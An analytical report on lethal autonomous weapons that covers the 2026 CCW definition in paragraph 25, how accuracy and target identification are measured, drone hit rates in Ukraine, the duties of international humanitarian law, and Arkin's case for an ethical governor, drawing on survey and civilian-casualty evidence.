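# Autonomous weapons without a human in the loop: accuracy, meaningful human control and the case for restriction

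## What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Its sensors scan an area, its software compares the readings with a stored pattern (the target profile), and the weapon attacks when the match is close enough. People still decide whether to launch it, where, for how long and against what kind of object, but not which particular object it will hit or when. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

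Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for radars and crashes into them, has arguably counted as an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the new and urgent problem is the spread of modern machine learning into many more military settings than the older, tightly bounded systems reached. Battlefield evidence is patchy. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous. A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a test in which drones had full authority to choose and kill targets, but Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons.

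States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's drafting body, the Group of Governmental Experts, adopted a report whose paragraph 25 describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries backed the text, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune.

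### The stages of an attack

Armed forces usually break an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, draws on this sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). For example, a surveillance drone finds a mobile rocket launcher, which appears as a shape on a road. Analysts fix its position, and the drone tracks it as it moves. At the targeting step, people work out what the shape is, whether to attack it and with what. The attackers then fire on it (engage), collect what intelligence they can (exploit) and assess the damage.

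Software can take over part of nearly every step of an attack. It can pick shapes out of video, track a moving object, steer a missile and compare images from before and after a strike. A weapon can do all of this without being autonomous. Whether it is autonomous depends on two tasks in the targeting step: identifying a target, such as recognising that an object on the road is a rocket launcher, and selecting it, which means deciding that this launcher is what to hit. Sari treats selection without a human as the core of the definition, because it separates autonomous weapons from software that informs a human choice and from weapons that deliver force to a target somebody has already picked.

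Even with the Harpy, people make some of the targeting decisions. Before it takes off, they have decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled a library of radar signatures and fixed how close a match must be. The drone then circles over its assigned area, listens for emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. Nobody needs to know beforehand where any radar is. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can do more of the target selection itself. In one mode, its software learns what types of target look like before the strike and matches the view from its camera against them. It therefore uses a vehicle's appearance as a proxy for the facts that determine whether the vehicle is a lawful target, whereas the Harpy detects a radar by its transmissions.

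### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are often classified by the role a person plays in their attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising it.

The US Department of Defense sets out its own categories in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if it lets the operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

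Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised category. "Out of the loop" covers the autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised. The match is loosest for "fire and forget" missiles. An operator picks a target and launches, and the missile locks on later, when nobody can approve what it does. The Pentagon still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that its seeker, once switched on, will detect only the chosen target.

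The category can also depend on how an army uses a weapon. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission alone. But in 2023 the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call once the drone finds a possible target. A drone used that way is semi-autonomous, though it would otherwise count as operator-supervised.

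### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 of the report describes what is to be regulated but bans nothing. Pakistan's delegate stressed on 31 August that the prohibitions and legal consequences are set out elsewhere in the report, according to the automatic transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). France made the same argument for a broad description. China still worried that a broad description could hold back future technology, and India was concerned because many of the components also have civilian uses.

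The opening phrase is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The United States disliked those words and wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, finds and engages the target. Russia wanted to make sure the wording covered systems whose sensors, command post and launcher are separate units. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), using the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording left the station out because the battery can fire without the data, but under the new wording the two might well be "operating together".

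The next phrase is "capable of". China had asked for words confining the category to systems designed to kill people, and India also preferred "designed to". In den Bosch refused. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September he recorded the group's understanding that the category depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons explains the caution. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to burn things or people, and states have argued ever since about white phosphorus, which burns people, though armies buy it to make smoke.

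A capability test closes that loophole, but Sari warns that, read literally, it could make a sensor part of a weapon system merely because its data might one day be used in an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, might then have to give the sensor the legal review that the treaty requires for new weapons.

The capability in question is "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. According to Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, some delegations had used the word to mean drawing up the target profile, while others meant recognising an object in the field that fits the profile. Under the first meaning, the definition would cover almost nothing, since people write the profiles for most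 autonomous weapons, including the Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, raised this objection. Sari would have deleted the word again, arguing that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The word stayed in, so the definition covers much only if "identify" has the second meaning.

States also disagreed about whether the definition should include lethality. The adopted text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The United States, Russia, China and India were among the states that wanted lethality included, and they could point out that the group's mandate concerns lethal systems. Russia added that the paragraph would otherwise cover attacks that wreck infrastructure but kill nobody. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others answered that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality,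 and that death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a property of it. Varella suspects that some supporters of including lethality want a narrow treaty or no negotiations at all.

Both camps got part of what they wanted, with the words about loss of life in the opening sentence and effects covered in subparagraph (b). The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), spelled out the idea behind (b), which is that a weapon still meets the definition if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects. In den Bosch read the two provisions together as covering any system that can cause loss of life. A drone that can kill a tank crew is therefore covered even when it hits an empty tank. An autonomous radio jammer that cannot kill anyone seems to fall outside the definition, though the Pentagon's directive also applies to non-lethal weapons.

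### Why choosing a class of targets is not enough

The last phrase, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", caused the hardest argument, because a person always intervenes at some point. Under subparagraph (a), a weapon still meets the definition if people have only chosen a set of potential targets or the characteristics of those targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or specific group of targets.

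Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley. She has chosen a class of target, but the drone identifies which objects are tanks and selects which ones to attack. If she has instead seen four tanks at a crossroads and sends the drone to destroy those four, she has chosen the specific targets herself. If choosing a class were enough to exclude a weapon from the definition, almost no weapon would meet it, because a person always specifies what kind of target to look for.

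The ICRC feared that someone could read "group of targets" to mean a whole category, such as "tanks". Pakistan went further, arguing that soldiers usually define groups by characteristics, so the exclusion could defeat the rule by exempting the very weapons that had brought the delegations to Geneva, munitions that search a wide area for a long time and choose their own targets. China had the opposite concern. It wanted to delete the sentence on potential targets because it thought the sentence might cover ordinary missiles.

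In den Bosch clarified for the record on 4 September that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system picks its own targets. This is very close to the Pentagon's rule, under which a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a particular model of tank does not.

A delay between choosing a target and striking it can still make it unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks. Brazil raised a related concern about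 munitions that can loiter for hours or days before striking a target that a person did choose, while the target's surroundings change. It proposed excluding a weapon from the definition only if the operator also determines the time and circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch did not include this proposal when he recorded the group's understandings.

### Six weapons against the definition

The conclusions below about paragraph 25 are based on its wording and the chair's explanations. No court or treaty body has ruled on any of them.

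| Weapon | Who or what picks the specific target | Pentagon category | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Nobody; the victim sets it off | Outside the directive | Arguable |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | The gun's software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | The munition | Autonomous | Inside |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Semi-autonomous at most | Outside |
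| Drone that homes in by itself for the last seconds | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Network of separate sensor, software and launcher | Depends on the set-up | Depends on the set-up | Inside if no person picks the target |

Whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "identify" means. A pressure plate reacts to weight and cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A mine identifies its target if identifying only means matching a signal to a preset pattern, such as a minimum weight, but not if it means telling one kind of thing from another. TRENDS Research counts mines among autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon avoids the question by leaving them out of its directive. During the debate, Chile observed that the UN description covers more than systems with AI, which helps the case for including mines. China wanted to exclude long-established weapons that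 other treaties already regulate. Subparagraph (c) allows states to exclude particular types later, and mines look like an obvious candidate.

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Radar detects the missile, and software aims and fires the gun, because a sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late. The sailor can switch the gun off, but it can engage targets without human intervention. Although its usual targets have nobody aboard, it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, which is enough for it to count as an autonomous weapon under a capability test. Few people want to ban these guns, and the Pentagon exempts such local defences from its special senior review.

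Homing in on a target in the last seconds of flight is different from selecting one. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep chasing a target after losing the radio link, but a pilot had flown the drone there and selected the target. Similarly, according to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, chose the final target groups on their screens, and software could carry on if the signal failed. If the software is allowed to look for a new target after losing the old one, however, no person has selected the new target. The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, concerns a similar distinction. A UN report of 2021 described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer,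 STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

Definitions written for a single machine don't fit networked weapons well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as using an "onboard" weapon, which fits a drone but not a radar on a hill that passes data to a computer in a bunker, which then fires a launcher ten kilometres away. Paragraph 25 fits better because it requires only that the components operate together. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes one such product, Anduril's Lattice, software that lets teams of unmanned systems collaborate under a single human operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for looking beyond the munition, because the lethal decision may happen in the software layer. This broader approach creates uncertainty, because different sensors may supply the data from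 one attack to the next. As Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!, it is therefore not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Software that only recommends targets to a person, who then chooses, falls outside the definition, a gap that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in the group's draft text.

### Three legal duties

An attack's lawfulness depends on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), chiefly on three duties that bind an attacker whatever the weapon. Whether the weapon fits paragraph 25 does not settle the question.

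Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus can be a lawful target while it serves as military transport but may not be one an hour later, even though it looks the same to a camera.

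Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Destroying a rocket launcher in an empty field raises no proportionality problem, but destroying the same launcher beside a crowded market might be unlawful. That depends on how many civilians are likely to die and how much the launcher matters to the fighting that day, and a target profile of the launcher does not include either fact.

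Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. It is easy to establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but the attacker must also check that the vehicle the sensor has just detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example in the Lieber Institute article.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about when that check can be made for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements before activation, and must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, will be lawful. Sari replies that at activation there is not yet a particular vehicle to check, so the machine must do some of the verifying. If the law forbade that, he argues, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The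 ICRC's answer is to set strict limits on targets, area and duration. Those limits would make the judgement much easier for a Harpy searching an empty stretch of sea for half an hour, but it is hard to see what a commander could honestly claim to have checked if the weapon were searching over a town for a whole day.

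## What accuracy means for a weapon

Suppose a drone dives at a vehicle and hits the middle of its bonnet. The drone hit accurately, but if its software mistook an ambulance for an ammunition truck, it identified the target inaccurately. Even if the vehicle was an ammunition truck, the attack may have been unlawful if a full school bus was passing. Hitting means landing on the point aimed at, identifying means recognising correctly what is there, and judging means working out whether the law allows the attack. A weapon that is excellent at hitting but poor at identifying will consistently destroy the wrong targets.

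### Hitting the point aimed at

The standard measure of how close a weapon's shots land to the aim point is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around that point within which half the shots land. If a crew aims 100 bombs with a CEP of 10 metres at the same point, about 50 will land within 10 metres of it.

The CEP also gives the chance of landing within any other distance r, provided the misses centre on the aim point and scatter equally in every direction in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution:

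P(hit within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Under that assumption, the chance of missing by more than r is e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the spread in each direction. The CEP is the distance at which this chance is one half, so we can also write the chance as 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

If a warhead must land within 5 metres of a target to destroy it, a weapon with a CEP of 10 metres has a 16% chance of success, and one with a CEP of 3 metres has an 85% chance. To have at least a 90% chance of destroying the target, an army would need fourteen of the less precise weapons but only two of the more precise ones. The less precise weapons would cause twelve more explosions in the area around the target, which is the basic reason better aim can spare bystanders.

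The formula describes only scatter, not failures such as a drone losing its radio link and crashing, or a warhead not exploding. Those failures matter a great deal in Ukraine, so people there usually talk about hit rates, the share of sorties that hit their target.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most carefully defined hit rate for them. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. In 43% of sorties, the team got the drone to the intended target, identified the target correctly and hit it, and the drone exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that the team turned down beforehand because of weather, faults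 or jamming. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, and Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones did so in roughly another 6%.

This was one team in one sector with heavy fighting. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) cites operators who put the success rate of most FPV missions at 10–15%, and that of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study draws on interviews, some of them with companies that make the guidance systems, so it is weaker evidence than a log of sorties.

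Jamming explains most of the interest in automated guidance. An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, and a jammer floods those frequencies with noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that each cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone during the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone nears the ground. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it without needing the link, a technique known as pixel lock.

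*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes a typical case. Russian jammers had stopped two piloted attacks on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. On the third try, the pilot locked a Bumblebee, a drone with automated guidance, on to the building. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot said he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without such guidance.

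Jajcay's numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement could come from beating interference alone. Of every 100 sorties, jamming and interference brought down 37, and 43 of the remaining 63 hit their target, or 68%. That is close to the 70–80% in the CSIS study, without any improvement in aim. The estimate is rough because the jammed targets may have been harder to hit for other reasons.

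Pilots' experience supports this. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, quotes a weapons officer in a drone regiment whose pilots would never use pixel lock while they still had video. It causes a "massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets, except those with a fairly regular outline, such as air defence systems and antennas. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. So automated guidance seems to do better than a pilot who loses the link, but worse than a skilled pilot who keeps it.

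The other figures from 2025 rest on weaker evidence. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes article, developers claimed an 80% hit rate while frontline commanders reported mixed results. DroneXL (2026) repeats a direct-hit rate of "over 70%" for the Bumblebee that comes from a sales pamphlet.

By 2026 the technology had spread much further. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, first on FPV drones and then on fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes far behind the front. One of these is the American-designed Hornet. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

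How often Hornets hit their targets is less clear. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 5 May that Ukraine had quadrupled its number of mid-range strikes, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. That is a count of strikes, not a hit rate. A Ukrainian deputy commander told NV that his unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week. He credits the Hornet's automation but also its price and availability, and a unit that launches more drones will hit more targets even if its hit rate stays the same. Helsing, which makes another AI-guided drone, the HX-2, told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the hit rate.

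All these figures are for drones that Ukraine flies, but Russia has similar weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik drone in May 2025. They describe it as striking by itself once an operator has chosen the target, but this description does not show how often it succeeds.

Hit rates also depend on the defences. When Ukrainian long-range drones saturate or break through Russian air defences, only about 10% reach their targets, according to a RUSI estimate in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That low rate is weak evidence of how well the drones navigate.

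With pixel lock, a person has already chosen the target, so the hit rate shows how often the weapon hits that target but gives almost no evidence of whether software can find the right one. For a weapon that detects its own targets, as the Hornet can, we also need to know how often those targets are the right ones, and someone would have to check what each strike hit to find out.

### Identifying the target

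Identification software can miss a real target or flag someone or something that isn't one. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags, and specificity is the share of everyone and everything else that it does not flag. How often a flag is right depends on both, and on the base rate, which is the share of people or objects scanned that are real targets.

Suppose software scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are combatants, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. (These numbers are invented, and results on a battlefield might be worse.) It flags 18,000 of the combatants and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians, or 1%. About 35% of the 27,800 people flagged are therefore civilians. Yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the software as 98.8% accurate, since it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly.

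The same software gives very different results in different places:

| Combatants per 1,000,000 people scanned | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |

The top row might describe a stretch of front that most civilians have fled, and the bottom row a city far behind it. Keeping a weapon away from civilians raises the base rate, so a larger share of its flags are correct even with the same software. This is one reason the ICRC's proposed limits on area matter. The same arithmetic applies to decision-support systems that rate a whole population, such as those behind the target lists in Gaza.

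Developers can also require a closer match before the software flags anyone. If sensitivity stayed the same, specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for 95% of flags in the middle row to be right. That is one mistake per thousand civilians instead of one per hundred. But a stricter threshold normally lowers sensitivity, so the weapon misses more enemy soldiers, and an army under attack may not accept that.

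A loitering weapon may scan the same person many times, which can increase the risk of a false positive. If each scan carried an independent 1% risk, a civilian who came into view ten times would face a risk of nearly 10%. In practice the scans are not independent, because the software will probably classify a farmer the same way each time, whether it correctly passes over him or mistakes his hoe for a rifle.

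### Why test results do not carry over to the battlefield

Sensitivity and specificity are measured on a particular set of images and can change when the images change. Image-recognition software learns whatever patterns separated the categories in its training images. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, such as a typical background or an unbroken outline, that stop working in other conditions. Engineers call this change in conditions a domain shift.

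In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues measured the effect of camouflage on a detector they trained at the Dutch research institute TNO. The training set was 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all uncamouflaged. The detector scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and combines naming the right type with locating the vehicle precisely in the picture, so it is not the percentage of vehicles identified correctly. Branches lowered the score most, followed by netting, and both break up a vehicle's outline.

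These were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test included the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90, so in this war a mix-up could mean firing on one's own side.

The team then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Better training data helps, but the best method reversed less than half of the drop in the score, and the engineers knew what kind of disguise to prepare for. The test set also had only 303 camouflaged images, and the team tried only one detector.

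An enemy can design patterns to defeat the software. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes such patterns for vehicles, which worked at every distance tested. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for soldiers, trained against simulated views from a moving drone at changing distances and angles, and reports that it significantly cuts detection rates.

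Camouflage hides soldiers from the software and also makes each flag less trustworthy. If camouflage halves sensitivity to 45% in the example above, the software flags only 9,000 combatants but still flags 9,800 civilians, because specificity is unchanged. The share of correct flags drops from 65% to 48%. If the army then loosens the threshold to find the hidden soldiers, false positives rise as well.

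Decoys cause the opposite mistake, making the software flag a target where there is none. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions. The CSIS study credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists them among the main things that confuse recognition software. Both are probably true at different times, because the software can be fooled when the other side changes its decoys or camouflage, until engineers retrain it on new images. Ukraine's Zvook network, which recognises aircraft and drones by sound, needs about a week of recordings before it can learn a new type.

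Unfamiliar terrain can also reduce accuracy. In the test that The New York Times watched, a drone chased a lone SUV along farm tracks in daylight and kept its lock through every turn, with no traffic, parked cars or power lines in the way. A street in a frontline city has all of those obstacles, and according to CSIS, the dense settings of eastern Ukraine often confuse both sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators. Neither account includes a figure for the loss of accuracy, so the effect of a new place is much less certain than the effect of branches and nets.

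Finally, the sensor may not record enough detail. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software can recognise targets up to 2 kilometres away in optimal conditions, but the average in combat is 1 kilometre. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade both ordinary and infrared cameras. Distance alone can also leave too little detail. At a range of 1 kilometre, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide captures a strip 2 kilometres across. Each pixel then covers about a metre, so a rifle almost disappears. A zoom lens captures more detail but less of the surroundings.

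Opponents also choose when to attack. Watling found that Ukrainian assaults usually begin at thermal crossover, when contrast in thermal images is poor, and in bad weather if possible. A detector's average performance over a year of mixed conditions would therefore overstate how well it works when an attack begins. Soldiers also see poorly in fog, and whether people or machines make fewer mistakes overall is a separate question.

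### Judging whether an attack is lawful

Even if software labelled everything correctly, the labels might not separate lawful targets from other people. The label "armed man" may be correct for a surrendering soldier, a soldier too badly wounded to fight and a farmer carrying a rifle, and the law protects all three.

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A surrendering soldier may still have a rifle on his back, and in Ukraine he may have only a drone to surrender to. The CSIS study opens with a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. A pilot watching the video can see raised hands and turn the drone away. Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, which would help, but the weapon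 would also have to keep checking after it locked on. Software that only tracks a patch of pixels will keep following a man after he drops his weapon.

Wounds are harder to recognize from the air. A soldier lying motionless in a ditch may be unconscious, asleep, dead or taking aim. Attacking him is unlawful if his wounds have left him unconscious, but a sleeping soldier is a lawful target, and so is a wounded one who keeps shooting. These men can look the same in a video frame. A person watching might wait for a movement, or remember that a shell landed there a minute ago. A machine could do some of this, but only if its designers had built it to wait and to keep track of earlier events.

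Whether the farmer may lawfully be attacked can depend on facts that are not visible. He is a civilian who carries the rifle to guard his sheep. If he shoots at a passing patrol, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection while he does so. His protection therefore depends on what he is doing and why, and often on what happened in the village that morning. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

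Developers normally measure specificity against the labels in their test images, so if the label is "armed man", flagging the farmer counts as a success. Suppose that 2% of the 980,000 civilians in the earlier example carry rifles, and that the software flags 90% of them, as it does with combatants. That would add 17,640 civilians to the list and lower the share of flagged people who are combatants to about 40%, but the software's test results would not change.

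It is difficult for a person to supply the missing facts for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points out that the weapon's users will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Although they can know that there are no shepherds in a minefield, they cannot know in advance which soldier will surrender.

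How much a label leaves out depends on the target. The label "active air defence radar" nearly establishes that the object is a military objective, but it doesn't show whether civilians are beside it. Radars and air defence systems are also among the easier objects to recognise, since they emit distinctive signals or have regular outlines. People change their posture, clothes and intentions, and whether it is lawful to attack them can change within seconds.

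## Whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case that they would in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly in war, only better than soldiers do. His argument needs four premises, though he says little about the last:

1. Soldiers harm civilians partly because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or trying to protect themselves.
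2. Machines have no such feelings, and an army can afford to lose them.
3. Engineers can build machines that identify targets and apply the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Armies with these machines will not attack so much more often that the gain disappears.

Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to record crimes by their own side. But in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) he wrote that machines would outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

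### What the soldier surveys measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey from the Iraq war, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to the Sun Journal, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines completed it. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. When the survey asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not agree.

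These numbers are troubling, but "mistreating" meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. The survey supports the claim that stressed soldiers behave worse, but it did not measure how many civilians the troops killed, or why, so it can't show what share of civilian deaths would disappear if nobody were stressed. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. That figure combines witnesses with killers, so it doesn't show how many men killed anyone unlawfully.

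### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype of the software that his third premise requires. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires, and it works as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack on a target it has detected.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The target's identification must also reach a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
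3. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for that mission. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It checks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets the most damage allowed for each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. If every option exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.
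6. It either permits the attack or reports which rule stopped it, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

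Arkin's team made up the weapon statistics and the damage table, so these simulations show that the governor's logic runs, but not that it would protect anyone. The governor also depends on accurate information. If the recognition software labels a shepherd as a fighter with enough certainty, no prohibition applies to him. Arkin acknowledges this and lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

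### How armies kill civilians by mistake

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four figures on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one figure appeared to have a weapon slung over its back. The commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one girl and wounded four.

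CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. The other main type of case is collateral damage, in which an attack on a real target also harms civilians nearby. CNA's Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, add that most of the harm they have seen came from something the attackers did not anticipate, such as a family inside a building or a person walking into the target area.

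The breakdown was different in the air war against Islamic State. For the New York Times article *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed the 216 cases in Pentagon files she had obtained in which the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. The newspaper also investigated strike sites on the ground.

| Factor | Share of cases in Pentagon files | Share of incidents at sites visited | Share of casualties at those sites |
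|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The casualty shares add up to more than 100% because one strike can involve both mistakes. The files probably differ from the findings at the sites because officers reviewing aerial video can repeat the mistake that led to the strike. CNA's higher figure for misidentification comes from a different war, with many more American troops on the ground.

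This evidence does not show that malice is rare, because Lewis and Ilachinski's categories cover only accidental harm and the Pentagon files concern air strikes by a military that says it tries to avoid harming civilians. Where commanders want to kill civilians, a robot without anger would not help, because the same commanders would decide what it was prohibited from doing.

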